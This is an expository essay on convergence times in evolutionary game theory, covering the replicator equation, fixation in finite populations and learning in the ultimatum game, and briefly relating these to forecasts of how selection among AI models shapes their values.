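# How Long Evolutionary Games Take to Reach Equilibrium, and What That Means for Predicting AI Values

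## Equilibrium predictions and the time they need

Evolutionary game theory is the study of populations whose members interact and pass on their behavior in proportion to how well they do in those interactions. The biologist John Maynard Smith took the mathematics that game theorists in economics had used to work out what rational players would do and applied it to animals that do not reason about their choices. Economists have since used the biological version to describe people who learn by trial and error.

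Most results in the field concern equilibria, which are states a population stays in once it reaches them. A typical argument is that strategy A earns more than strategy B, so the population will end up playing A. This argument can be valid but useless as a forecast, because the population may need ten thousand rounds of copying to reach that equilibrium while the conditions that favour A last for only fifty.

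Arguments about AI can take the same form. Developers copy and build on the systems that do well and drop the ones that do badly, so, the argument goes, competition will eventually determine which values AI systems have. How much this predicts about the next few models depends on how many rounds of selection that takes. We can learn how to count those rounds from games far simpler than the AI industry.

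### A game and its equilibria

A game is a list of strategies together with the payoff that each strategy earns against each other one. The stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau, has two strategies. Two hunters can each go after a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or after a hare, which either can catch alone. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, values a stag at 10 units, which the hunters split, and a hare at 3. The payoffs to the hunter in the row are then:

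| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 5 | 0 |
| Hunts hare | 3 | 3 |

In a large population of such hunters who meet at random, a share x hunt stag. A stag hunter meets another stag hunter with probability x, so she earns 5x on average. A hare hunter earns 3 whatever the others do.

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player gains by switching strategy alone. This game has three. If everyone hunts stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 5 to 3. If everyone hunts hare, a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. If exactly 60% hunt stag, both strategies earn 3, so nobody gains by switching.

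The third of these is fragile because, unlike the other two, it is not an evolutionarily stable strategy, a concept introduced by Maynard Smith. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone plays it. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, give the exact conditions. The strategy must do better against itself than the alternative does against it, or, if those two payoffs are equal, it must do better against the alternative than the alternative does against itself. Hunting stag meets the first condition, because against a stag hunter stag earns 5 and hare earns 3. Hunting hare also meets it, because against a hare hunter hare earns 3 and stag earns 0. Hunting stag 60% of the time fails. Every strategy earns 3 against it, so the second condition applies, and against a pure stag hunter it earns 4.2 while another stag hunter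 would earn 5.

### The replicator equation

Nothing so far describes how the shares of strategies in a population change over time. The standard model of this change is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker proposed in 1978. In it, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff.

Miękisz derives it from a head count. Let n be the number of stag hunters and N the size of the whole population, so that x = n/N. Let u be the average payoff to a stag hunter, v the average payoff to a hare hunter, and m the average over everybody. During a short interval of length h, a fraction h of the population plays the game, and each of those players leaves behind as many copies as her payoff. Everyone else carries on unchanged. The new head counts are

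new n = (1 − h)n + h·n·u

new N = (1 − h)N + h·N·m

Dividing the first line by the second gives the new share. Subtract the old share, divide by h, let h shrink to zero, and what remains is

dx/dt = x(u − m)

With two strategies the average is m = xu + (1 − x)v, and substituting that in gives a more useful form:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(u − v)

In the stag hunt this is x(1 − x)(5x − 3). The last factor is positive when x is above 60% and negative when it is below, so the share of stag hunters rises towards 100% from any start above that threshold and falls towards zero from any start below it. Each of these two sets of starting points is a basin of attraction. The factor x(1 − x) affects only the speed of change, which is slow when either strategy is rare because there are then few hunters whose strategy can spread or few left to displace.

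The replicator equation can apply even when nobody breeds or dies. Miękisz points out that x(1 − x) is also the probability that a randomly picked player hunts stag while a randomly picked opponent hunts hare, so the same equation describes people who copy those they meet, with an intensity that depends on the difference in payoffs. *Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994) starts from a cruder learning rule. An agent occasionally compares her recent reward, which is partly luck, with a fixed aspiration level. If the reward falls short, she gives up her strategy and copies a randomly chosen member of the population, sometimes making a mistake. Players of the worse strategy give up more often and common strategies attract more copiers, and in a large population the average of these switches follows the replicator equation. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995)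 lists several other learning models that lead to the same equation.

Roca and colleagues list four assumptions behind the equation: an infinitely large population, random meetings, no mutation, and growth that is linear in the payoff difference. Many of the possible errors in a forecast of timing come from the first and third. In a finite population the mix of strategies drifts by chance, and occasional mutations can reintroduce a strategy that had vanished.

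### Why a stable equilibrium can be slow to arrive

Some theorems connect the equation to the equilibria. If every switch away from a Nash equilibrium carries a strict loss, the population returns to it after any small disturbance. If a population that starts with every strategy present converges to some state, that state is a Nash equilibrium. These theorems describe what happens as time goes to infinity, so they hold whether the population takes three generations or three million to reach equilibrium.

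The general two-strategy game makes the reason visible. Call the four payoffs a and b (top row) and c and d (bottom row). The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = (a − c + d − b) · x(1 − x)(x − x*), where x* = (d − b)/(a − c + d − b)

The threshold x* is a ratio of payoff differences, so multiplying all the differences by ten, or by a hundredth, leaves the threshold, the equilibria and their basins of attraction unchanged. But the factor in front scales with the differences, so every travel time scales inversely with them.

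Suppose that 70% of a population playing the stag hunt starts out hunting stag, and that one generation is the time in which each member plays once on average. Integrating the equation with the payoffs in the table shows that the population reaches 99% stag hunters in about 2.7 generations. Now suppose that the hunt is a minor part of life, so that a hare hunter leaves exactly one copy, a successful stag hunter leaves 1.02, and an unsuccessful one leaves 0.97. These payoff differences are a hundredth of the old ones. The equilibria are the same, so an analyst who looked only at them would miss that going from 70% to 99% now takes about 272 generations.

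How fast the population changes depends on the selection strength, s, which is the difference in growth rate per generation, u − v. In the stag hunt, s varies with x. Where s is constant, the time a strategy needs to take over depends only on s and on its starting and finishing shares. Factors outside the game can change s. In the simplest version of Binmore and Samuelson's learning model, luck is spread evenly over some range, and doubling that range halves the difference between the rates at which the two kinds of player give up their strategies. The population then takes twice as long to make the same change, even though the game and its equilibria stay the same.

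The replicator equation separates where a population goes from how fast it gets there, but this separation can fail in other models. In Binmore and Samuelson's full model, which includes a finite population and mistakes, adding a constant to every fitness can change which equilibrium the population favours over very long periods. Roca and colleagues review a second exception, in which selection is fast compared with interaction. If each player meets only one opponent before selection acts, a strategy's success depends on chance pairings rather than on its average payoff. Robson and Vega-Redondo found that a population playing a stag hunt with occasional mistakes then favours the stag equilibrium, whereas earlier work with many meetings per round had found that it favours the safer hare equilibrium. Speeding up selection without also speeding up interactions may therefore change where the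 population ends up.

### Four horizons

Binmore and Samuelson distinguish four time horizons and argue that the right method of analysis depends on which one the analyst cares about.

In the short run, the population still behaves much as it did at the start. Gale and colleagues suggest that people in a laboratory start by following norms from outside that the framing of the experiment happens to trigger. In the medium run, the players begin to learn and the population responds to selection. In the long run, the population may reach an equilibrium, and if there are several, the starting point determines which one. The replicator equation is the appropriate tool for studying the long run.

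In the ultralong run, random shocks occasionally move the population from one basin of attraction to another. After enough of these jumps, the starting point stops mattering, and the population visits each equilibrium with a definite frequency, often spending nearly all its time at one. The replicator equation doesn't capture this behavior because it averages away the rare runs of luck that cause the jumps. The wait for a jump can also be extremely long. For one example with 100 players, Binmore and Samuelson put the expected wait at about 3 × 10^5 periods or about 1.7 × 10^72, depending on how mistakes enter the model.

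Kandori, Mailath and Rob, who did some of the founding work on what Binmore and Samuelson call the "ultralong run", call it the "long run". Two economists can therefore both write "long-run equilibrium" and mean waiting times that differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. A less ambiguous name for the ultralong-run kind is "stochastically stable equilibrium", the one a population occupies nearly all the time in the very long run when mistakes are very rare.

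Gale and colleagues prefer to theorise about the long run because they think long-run predictions often depend only on the broad features of a learning process, while medium-run predictions depend on its fine details. They concede that much of the experimental data consists of snapshots from the medium run, and they guess that the ultralong run is too long to be relevant to that data. They think experimenters should give subjects enough incentive and practice to reach the long run.

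Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In all three games they studied, the standard equilibrium gives almost all the money to one side. Over ten rounds, players in two of the games moved quickly to that equilibrium. Players in the third, an ultimatum game (one player proposes a split, and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing), stayed far from it. Roth and Erev then simulated all three games with several simple learning rules that lead to different outcomes in the long run. Over tens or hundreds of rounds, the rules gave similar predictions, which matched how the players behaved. One rule approaches the standard equilibrium in all three games, but in the ultimatum game it is changing very slowly by round 100 and gets there only by about round 1,000,000.

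In these games, the long-run outcomes depended on the details of the learning rule, but the early path did not. That is decent evidence against the worry about fine details, at least for these games, though Roth and Erev themselves say that three games are a small sample. Their approach still seems the better starting point for predicting the behaviour of a real population, because forecasters mostly can't make sure that a population reaches the long run, as experimenters can with a game.

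### Convergence time and environment time

Roth and Erev also make a simpler argument from labour markets. Roth and his co-authors had studied the history of several markets that match workers to jobs once a year. None had gone more than fifty years, or fifty rounds, without a change so large that it created a different game, to which participants had to start adapting again.

This suggests testing any equilibrium prediction by comparing two numbers. Convergence time is the number of generations a population needs to come within a stated distance of the equilibrium. Environment time is the number of generations for which the payoffs stay roughly fixed. A generation here is one round of selection, such as an animal's lifetime, a hiring season or the release of a new AI model. Both times are counted in generations because a decade contains only ten rounds of an annual labour market but many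 more generations of bacteria.

The predicted time depends on the stated distance from equilibrium, because under the replicator equation a population never reaches 100%. In the weak version of the stag hunt, reaching 99% takes 272 generations, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes about 117 more. The time also depends on the starting point. A population that begins at 61% rather than 70% needs about 200 more generations.

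In an environment that lasts fifty generations, like the most durable of the labour markets, that population goes from 70% stag hunters to 76% by the time the payoffs change. Whether the prediction "everyone will hunt stag" is right depends on which of three claims is meant.

One is a claim about direction, that the share of stag hunters will rise. This requires only the sign of the payoff difference at the population's current state, and it came true. It is the easiest claim to defend, but near a threshold, such as the 59% at which the sign flips here, it requires a good measurement of the population's current state. With three or more strategies, a strategy that is gaining now may also lose out later.

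Predicting speed also requires the size of the payoff difference, the current share, and the length of a generation. In this example, the share changed by six percentage points in fifty generations. Roth and Erev stress that knowing a path without its velocity may not be enough to predict behaviour. It was not enough in their simulated ultimatum game, because the learning rule would have taken longer than an experimenter's lifetime to reach equilibrium.

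Most equilibrium arguments appear to be for the endpoint claim, that the population will reach equilibrium and stay there. This claim requires the most, because the payoffs must stay constant and the model must remain accurate for the whole convergence time. Roth and Erev observe that the second condition gets harder to meet as change slows down, because forces the modeller left out as too weak to matter while the population was moving fast can dominate once it is barely moving. A convergence time much longer than the environment time therefore makes both conditions harder to meet, though the claim about direction may still hold.

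## One strategy that always does better: the time to take over

Convergence time is easiest to work out when one strategy earns more than its rival whatever the rest of the population does. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version Miękisz gives, two suspects who both stay silent get three years off their sentences, and two who both testify get one year off. If only one testifies, that suspect gets five years off and the other gets none. Testifying therefore gets a suspect two more years off if the partner stays silent and one more if the partner testifies. Staying silent is strictly dominated, which means another strategy earns more against every opponent.

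This game has only one equilibrium, and the better strategy has no threshold to cross to reach it. *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics* recounts Akin's 1980 proof that, under the replicator equation, the share of a strictly dominated strategy converges to zero if every strategy is present at the start. A short calculation gives the speed of convergence.

### The log-odds formula

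Suppose that the better strategy has a constant advantage s, so that the replicator equation reads dx/dt = s·x(1 − x). The odds of the better strategy are its share divided by its rival's share, x/(1 − x), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. Differentiating the log-odds gives

d/dt ln(x/(1 − x)) = (dx/dt) / (x(1 − x)) = s

So the log-odds rise by s every generation. The time from share x0 to share x1 is the distance in log-odds divided by s:

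T = [ln(x1/(1 − x1)) − ln(x0/(1 − x0))] / s

A share of 1% has log-odds of −4.595 and a share of 99% has log-odds of +4.595, so growing from 1% to 99% takes 9.19/s generations. That is 184 generations when s = 0.05 and 919 when s = 0.01. The formula applies to anything copied in proportion to its success, including successive AI models.

The calculation treats copying as continuous. If copying happens in separate rounds, and the better strategy leaves 1.05 copies for every one that its rival leaves, its odds grow by a factor of 1.05 per round. The log-odds rise by ln 1.05, or 0.0488, each round, so the same change takes 188 rounds. When the advantage is small, the two calculations give nearly the same time.

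The log-odds rise linearly, but the share follows an S-shaped curve. With s = 0.05, the share grows by 1.25 percentage points per generation when the population is evenly split, but by only 0.05 points when either strategy is down to 1%. The better strategy takes 48 generations to get from 1% to 10%, 88 to get from 10% to 90%, and 48 to get from 90% to 99%. Someone who watched only the first 48 generations would see a gain of nine points and might conclude that little was changing.

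The time to take over depends only weakly on the starting share, which enters through a logarithm. Making the better strategy ten times rarer at the start adds about 2.3/s generations, which is 46 when s = 0.05. At that value of s, a strategy that starts at one in a million takes 368 generations to reach 99%, twice as long as one that starts at 1%, although it is ten thousand times rarer at the start. Halving s also doubles the time. A rough estimate of the starting share is therefore good enough for a forecast, provided the estimate of s is accurate.

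In the prisoner's dilemma, the advantage of testifying falls from 2 when nearly everyone is silent to 1 when nearly everyone testifies, so going from 1% to 99% must take between 9.19/2 and 9.19 generations. Integrating the equation gives 6.6 generations. In large populations, most of the time passes while one of the two types is rare. *Stochastic dynamics for adaptation and evolution of microorganisms* (2016) gives the general rule for a newcomer that starts out rare in a population whose size is of order K. The first phase lasts about log K divided by the newcomer's advantage while it is rare. The last phase lasts about log K divided by the old type's disadvantage once the old type is rare. The middle phase does not get longer as the population grows.

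### When the advantage fades near the end

That rule breaks down if the old type's disadvantage disappears as the old type becomes rare. This happens when the two strategies earn the same against the better one and differ only against the worse one. The better strategy then has an advantage of k times y, where y is the share still playing the worse strategy, and the replicator equation becomes

dy/dt = −k·y²(1 − y)

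Once y is small, the factor 1 − y is close to 1 and 1/y rises by about k per generation, so the remaining share shrinks roughly like 1/(kt). With a constant advantage, it shrinks exponentially, losing the same fraction each generation. The table compares the two cases, starting from 1%, with s and k both equal to 0.05.

| Share of the better strategy | Generations, constant advantage | Generations, fading advantage |
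|---|---|---|
| 90% | 136 | 316 |
| 99% | 184 | 2,164 |
| 99.9% | 230 | 20,210 |

The better strategy starts with almost the same advantage in both populations. Cutting the other strategy's share to a tenth always takes about 46 generations in the first population, but in the second each such cut takes about ten times as long as the one before. Antal and Scheuring find a similar gap for a population of N players in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*. The number of generations needed for a complete takeover is proportional to ln N if the advantage lasts to the end, and to √N if it falls to zero at the end.

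With only two strategies, the worse one still dies out eventually. With three, it may survive. Suppose A does better than B only against a third strategy, C, and C is dying out. The log-odds of A against B rise by the sum of A's advantages over all generations, and that sum can be finite. If the advantage starts at 0.05 and shrinks by 5% per generation, the sum is 1, which takes A from half of the A and B players to only 73%. Here B is weakly dominated, meaning it never does better than A and sometimes does worse. *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics* notes that a weakly dominated strategy can persist at any positive share.

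Selection can also be faster than exponential under other learning rules. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) studies rules in which payoffs drive the acceleration of the strategies' shares rather than their speed, and proves that dominated strategies then die out at a rate exponential in t² instead of t. So even when only one strategy can win, forecasting how long it will need to take over requires knowing which kind of rule the population follows.

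### One better player in a finite population

A better strategy will win in an infinite population if it is present at all, but in a finite population, a single individual with that strategy may fail to pass it on through bad luck. The usual model of this is the Moran process. At each step, one of N individuals reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a randomly chosen individual. Each step has one birth and one death, so N steps make one generation.

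Give the newcomers a fitness of r and everyone else a fitness of 1. Whenever the number of newcomers changes, it is r times as likely to go up as down. The number therefore takes a biased random walk, which stops only at zero or at N. Reaching N is called fixation. Hindersin and Traulsen (2014), in *Counterintuitive properties of the fixation time in network-structured populations*, give the chance of fixation from i newcomers as

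(1 − 1/r^i) / (1 − 1/r^N)

With a 5% advantage in a population of 10,000, a single copy of the better strategy takes over 4.8% of the time. Otherwise it disappears, usually early on. Starting with 20 copies raises its chance to 62%, and starting with 100 copies, or 1% of the population, raises it to 99%. The log-odds formula is therefore safe to use when the strategy starts at 1% of a population this size, but not when it starts as a single copy.

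In very small populations, the advantage has little effect on which strategy takes over. Among ten individuals, a newcomer with the 5% advantage has a 12.3% chance of taking over, compared with 10% for a newcomer with no advantage. If the others have the 5% advantage, the newcomer's chance is 8%.

Antal and Scheuring extend the calculation to games, where fitness depends on whom a player meets. For a dominant strategy in a large population, the chance of fixation from one copy is 1 − d/b, where b is the newcomer's payoff against a resident and d is a resident's payoff against another resident. The newcomers' payoff against each other does not affect this chance, because a rare type almost never meets its own kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, a suspect who testifies against a silent one earns 5, while two silent suspects earn 3 each. One suspect who testifies in a large population of silent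 ones therefore takes over with probability 1 − 3/5, or 40%, and is more likely to die out.

The conditional fixation time is the average length of a takeover, counting only the cases in which the newcomer wins. For a 5% advantage and 10,000 individuals, the exact formula gives 276 generations. The log-odds formula, applied from one copy to all but one, gives 368.

Boenkost, Hermann and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves*. When a newcomer's descendants survive, it is mostly because they multiplied unusually fast while there were few of them, so over the whole takeover a successful family in effect starts with about 1/s members, which is 20 here. Near the end, chance quickly removes the last 1/s or so members of the old type. They prove that for moderate selection in large populations, the takeover lasts not 2·ln(N)/s generations but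 about 2·ln(sN)/s, which gives 249 in this example, reasonably close to the exact figure.

For comparison, a strategy with no advantage takes N − 1 generations on average when it does take over, which is 9,999 here. Antal and Scheuring also prove that, in any given game, the average time for one A player to take over a population of B players equals the average time for one B player to take over a population of A players. In a large population the worse strategy takes over far less often, but it is no slower when it does. The speed of a completed takeover is therefore no evidence that the better strategy won.

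### Waiting for a strategy that nobody plays yet

Under the replicator equation, a strategy that nobody plays stays at zero forever. A better strategy must first arise by mutation or experiment, and its first users then have to avoid dying out. If m such newcomers appear in the whole population per generation, the average wait for a successful one is 1/(m × the chance of fixation) generations. With one newcomer every hundred generations and a 4.8% chance of fixation for each, the average wait is about 2,100 generations, nearly eight times as long as the takeover that follows.

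Boenkost and colleagues cite a proof by Udomchatpitak and Schweinsberg that when newcomers are rare enough, each takeover is negligibly short compared with the wait before it, which is of order 1/(s·m). The size of the advantage then matters mainly because it determines how many attempts fail. When newcomers are more common, at a rate of around 1/log N per generation, several families of them can spread at once, competing with each other.

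So far everyone could copy everyone else. Hindersin and Traulsen restrict copying to the links of a network and work out all six connected networks of four individuals. In a star, where three individuals connect only to a fourth in the centre, a better newcomer is more likely to take over than in a fully mixed group, but the takeover is slower. When the newcomer has no advantage, a takeover takes about 23 steps in the star and 9 in the mixed group. The star may still reach a takeover sooner if most of the total time is spent waiting for a newcomer that succeeds.

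Adding a link can also slow the spread. A strategy with no advantage takes 10 steps to take over a ring of four, but 10.7 steps if a link is added across the middle.

### Why constant mutation can make selection reliably fast

When mutation keeps supplying every strategy, no strategy is lost for good and the starting point soon stops mattering. Panageas (2016), in *Evolutionary Markov Chains, Potential Games and Optimization*, illustrates this with coloured balls. In each generation, every red ball leaves one number of copies and every blue ball leaves another. A random draw then reduces the total to N, and each drawn ball changes colour with a small probability.

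Suppose a red ball leaves 21 copies for every 20 a blue one leaves, and 0.1% of balls mutate to the other color each generation. A very large population then settles at 97.9% red. Near that point, the remaining gap shrinks by nearly 5% per generation, about as fast as it would without mutation. Even if the population starts with no red balls, it is 90% red after about 130 generations.

The mix of types in a finite population keeps fluctuating, so we measure the mixing time, which is the number of generations until the probability of each possible state is close to its long-run value, whatever the starting state. Panageas, Srivastava and Vishnoi prove in *Evolutionary Dynamics in Finite Populations Mix Rapidly* that for this kind of model, with any fixed number of types, the mixing time grows no faster than log N. This is a strong result because 40 types and 10,000 individuals give more than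 2^300 possible states, yet the population needs to visit only a tiny fraction of them before its starting point stops mattering. Part of their motivation was medical, since the mixing time of a virus population inside a patient is relevant to how long a drug treatment has to last.

This is the best general case for expecting selection to be fast, but it comes with conditions. The theorem covers any rule that gives next generation's expected shares as a smooth function of the current ones, provided that an infinitely large population following the rule

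- has exactly one resting point, with every type present at it,
- reaches that point from every start, and
- closes in on it at an exponential rate once it is near.

The theorem also requires a large enough population, and log N is multiplied by a constant that depends on the rule. Panageas and colleagues hold the number of types and the rate of approach fixed and do not try to make the constant small. A forecaster can therefore use the theorem to see how the time grows with population size, but not whether it is 50 generations or 5,000. In the example with the balls, the rate of approach comes almost entirely from the 5% advantage, so a smaller advantage would slow the approach, as it does in the log-odds formula.

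If there are several stable resting points, as in the stag hunt, Panageas shows that the mixing time grows exponentially with N instead, because the population gets stuck near one of them. The same holds if the rule has a stable cycle.

The fading advantage fails the third condition. Panageas and colleagues give a simple example of this, a rule that moves a population from distance x to distance x − x³ from its resting point. The rule has only one resting point, and the population converges to it from every start, but each step covers a smaller fraction of the remaining distance. Going from a distance of 0.1 to 0.01 takes nearly 5,000 steps, and going from 0.01 to 0.001 takes nearly half a million.

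## The ultimatum game: selection that weakens before it finishes

A weakly dominated strategy can survive if the opponents it does badly against disappear first. The best-studied example is refusing low offers in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money and both get nothing if the responder refuses.

A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. This outcome is the subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is also the best one in situations that never come up. The game has many other Nash equilibria. For example, if every proposer offers 40% and every responder refuses anything less, nobody gains by switching alone. Refusing low offers is weakly dominated, because it never earns a responder more than accepting them and earns less only when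 a low offer arrives, which doesn't happen in this equilibrium.

In the first experiment on the game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published in 1982, the most common offer was half. *Changing behaviour under unfairness* (Arioli, Lucchetti and Valente, 2024) reports that the typical agreement in such experiments is about 65:35 and that responders typically refuse an 80:20 split.

### Why the pressure on refusers fades

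Gale and colleagues reduce the game to two possible offers for dividing 4 units. The high offer gives each player 2, and responders always accept it. The low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1, and responders may refuse it. The table lists the proposer's payoff first.

| | Responder accepts low offers | Responder refuses low offers |
|---|---|---|
| High offer | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Low offer | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

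Let x be the share of proposers who make the low offer and y the share of responders who refuse it. A low offer earns 3(1 − y) on average, and a high offer earns 2. A responder who refuses loses 1 each time she meets a low offer, so on average she earns x less than one who accepts. The replicator equations for the two populations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 3y)

dy/dt = −x·y(1 − y)

Low offers spread when fewer than a third of responders refuse them and become rarer when more than a third do. The share of refusers always falls, at a speed proportional to the share of low offers. Suppose that well over a third of responders refuse. Proposers then abandon low offers, so refusers meet fewer of them and lose less by refusing. If low offers disappear before the refusers' share has fallen to a third, the remaining refusers survive because nobody makes them an offer they would refuse.

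A short calculation shows how far refusers can fall. If refusing a low offer costs h, the refusers' disadvantage is h·x, and by the log-odds formula their log-odds fall by that amount per generation. Suppose low offers start at a share x0 and decay at a rate r, so that x = x0·e^(−rt). Adding up the disadvantage over all future generations gives

total fall in log-odds = h·x0/r

With h = 0.1, x0 = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the total is 0.25. Refusers therefore fall from 50% to about 44% and stay there. If low offers had stayed at 50%, refusers would have fallen to 1% after 92 generations.

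The formula gives an upper limit whenever low offers decay at least that fast. Under the replicator equation, a strategy with a constant disadvantage r decays more slowly than that while it is still common, so −ln(1 − x0) replaces x0 in the formula, and the refusers end at 41%.

Refusers do better if proposers learn faster than responders, because low offers then disappear sooner. In the game itself, r depends on how many refusers are left. Dividing one replicator equation by the other and integrating shows that (1 − x)/(y(1 − y)²) stays constant as the two populations change, so we can work out where any starting point leads. If half the proposers make low offers and 70% of responders refuse them, high offers reach 99% after about seven generations, and just under half of the responders remain refusers permanently. If only 50% refuse at the start, the share of low offers falls from 50% to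 41%, but by then only a third of responders still refuse. Low offers then become more common again, and the populations go to the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

With these payoffs, exactly a third of all possible starting points lead to high offers. Arioli and colleagues prove that a boundary of this kind exists for any pair of offers. If the high offer is half the money, they find that the proportion of starting points leading to high offers is smallest when the low offer is about a quarter. The proportion rises towards half as the low offer approaches zero, because refusers lose so little by turning down a tiny offer that their numbers barely decline.

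### Forty offers, and what mistakes do

In the larger version that Gale and colleagues ran on a computer, the players divide 40 units. A proposer offers any whole number from 1 to 40, and a responder's strategy is the smallest offer she accepts. In each population, the 40 strategies start with equal shares. The calculation runs until no share changes in its first 15 decimal places. By then virtually all proposers offer 9, a little over 20% of the total, while the subgame-perfect equilibrium is an offer of 1.

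The responders still range from those who accept anything to those who insist on 9. A few who refuse low offers are enough to keep offers high. A proposer who offers 9 keeps 31, and one who offers 8 keeps 32 if the responder accepts, so offering 8 earns less on average if more than 1 in 32 responders would refuse it. Offering 1 earns less than offering 9 if more than about a fifth would refuse.

This calculation has no way to reintroduce a strategy that has nearly vanished. Gale and colleagues therefore add noise by having a small fraction of each population misread the game and pick one of the 40 strategies at random. Proposers' mistakes keep some low offers in the population, so selection against refusers never stops completely, while responders' mistakes keep adding new refusers. The next table gives the most common offer once the shares are constant to 15 decimal places.

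| Proposers' noise | Responders' noise 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| none | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If responders make mistakes ten times as often as proposers, the offer is 9. If proposers make mistakes ten times as often as responders, the offer is 2 or 3, and if they make them a hundred times as often, it is 1. Making both kinds of mistake rarer by the same factor hardly changes the outcome.

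The two-offer game shows why the ratio matters. When low offers are rare, accepting and refusing them earn almost the same, so even a weak force can move responders from one to the other. Movement between equally good strategies is called drift. The responders' mistakes pull them towards an even split between accepting and refusing, while the few low offers that proposers make by mistake pull them towards accepting. The first pull is proportional to the responders' noise level and the second to the proposers', so the balance depends only on the ratio of the two noise levels. High offers are stable if responders are more than 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8, times as noisy as proposers. The share of responders who refuse low offers then settles between 41% and 50%.

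The time it takes to reach the final state depends on how common mistakes are, though the state itself does not. Suppose proposers and responders in the two-offer game are equally noisy, so high offers are not stable, and half the responders refuse low offers at the point when such offers have become rare. Integrating the equations shows that the refusers take about 50 generations to fall from half to a third if 1% of players misread the game, but about 3,900 if 0.01% do. Throughout, nearly all proposers make the high offer.

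Gale and colleagues find a similar delay in the forty-offer game when they stop each calculation as soon as the first five decimal places of the proposers' shares stop changing. At that point, the most common offer is 9 in 21 of the 25 combinations of noise levels, usually after each player has had about 12 chances to reconsider. In the other four it is 7. The most common offer has not reached 1 in any of the 25, though it eventually does in seven. Someone who tests for equilibrium this way may therefore mistake a slowly changing population for one that has stopped.

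How much this explains about people depends on which side makes more mistakes. Gale and colleagues argue that people pay less attention when less is at stake. When offers are low, a responder has little to lose by choosing badly and a proposer has a lot, so responders should make more mistakes. They ran calculations for 16 settings in which each side makes fewer mistakes as its stakes rise, and the offer settled at 9 in all of them.

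The finding about the size of the offer is less robust. If all responders start out insisting on the same amount, 9 or less, the final offer is usually that amount. The offer also depends on which mistakes responders make, and is lower when those mistakes are concentrated near zero. The authors ask readers not to remember their results for the 20% figure.

In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) raise a more serious objection, that random mistakes are biased. Strategies drawn evenly from the whole range have an average minimum of about half the money, so once selection has pushed the minimums down, most mistakes push them back up. The results changed when they replaced these mistakes with small steps up or down from a player's current strategy.

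This weakens the case that mistakes can hold offers up permanently. It doesn't affect the calculation without noise, where the offer also settled at 9, or the limit of h·x0/r, because neither involves mistakes. So refusers can survive for a long time without biased mistakes, but whether they survive forever depends on the kind of mistakes people make.

*Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* connects the two versions by finding a separate two-offer game inside the full game for each possible equilibrium offer. Lower offers are easier to stabilise, partly because a proposer who offers less keeps more, and so loses more if the offer is refused.

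### Ten rounds in the laboratory

Roth and Erev found that play moved quickly to equilibrium in two games, a market game and a best-shot game. In the market game, several buyers, usually nine, bid for one object, and the seller accepts or rejects the highest bid. In equilibrium the seller gets practically everything. In the best-shot game, two players choose in turn how much to contribute to a shared good, and only the larger contribution counts. In equilibrium the first player contributes nothing and earns $3.70, while the second pays for the good and earns $0.42.

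Subjects played ten rounds, each against different opponents. The ultimatum and market experiments took place in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States. By the tenth round of the market game, between almost 40% and over 70% of bids were at the highest feasible prices, depending on the country. In the best-shot game, when players knew each other's payoffs, every first player had learned to contribute nothing. In the ultimatum game, the most common demand in the first round was half the money in all four countries. By the tenth round it was still half in Slovenia and the United States, but 60% in Israel and either 55% or 60% in Japan.

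In the learning models, each player has a number, called a propensity, for every strategy, and chooses strategies with probabilities proportional to their propensities. After each round she adds her payoff to the propensity of the strategy she used. Roth and Erev tried three variants of this rule. In the first, a strategy disappears permanently once its probability falls below 1%. In the second, a player credits part of each payoff to neighbouring strategies, so she keeps experimenting. The third adds forgetting, which shrinks all propensities by 0.1% per round.

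These variants have very different long-run limits. Starting from random propensities, and with 10 units to divide, the most common demand after 100,000 rounds was 8 or 9 in 92 of 100 runs with forgetting, but in only 22 of 100 runs with the 1% cutoff. The subgame-perfect demand in this simplified game is 9. When Roth and Erev instead started the models from the choices that subjects made in the first two rounds, the average demands were almost the same over the length of an experiment:

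| | 1% cutoff | Experimenting | Experimenting and forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, round 10 | 5.47 | 5.49 | 5.49 |
| Israel, round 1,000 | 5.83 | 5.92 | 5.95 |
| Slovenia, round 10 | 5.00 | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Slovenia, round 1,000 | 5.12 | 5.25 | 5.31 |

An experimenter with ten rounds of data could not tell these models apart, and even a thousand rounds would leave the differences small.

The models slow down for two reasons. First, a proposer whose very high demand is refused loses a large share, while the responder who refuses it gives up little. Proposers therefore learn to moderate their demands faster than responders learn to accept them, and the pressure on responders to accept fades. Second, propensities accumulate, so each new payoff changes a player's behaviour less than the one before. Forgetting limits this second effect, and experimentation keeps extreme demands from vanishing,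 which is why the model with both eventually reaches the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

A model without learning would also predict the Slovenian results fairly well, so the ultimatum data alone are a weak test of the learning model. The other games provide better evidence, because the same learning rules produce fast changes in play there. In the simulated best-shot game with known payoffs, the chance that the first player contributes nothing rises from 59% at the start to nearly 80% by round 10 and over 90% by round 100.

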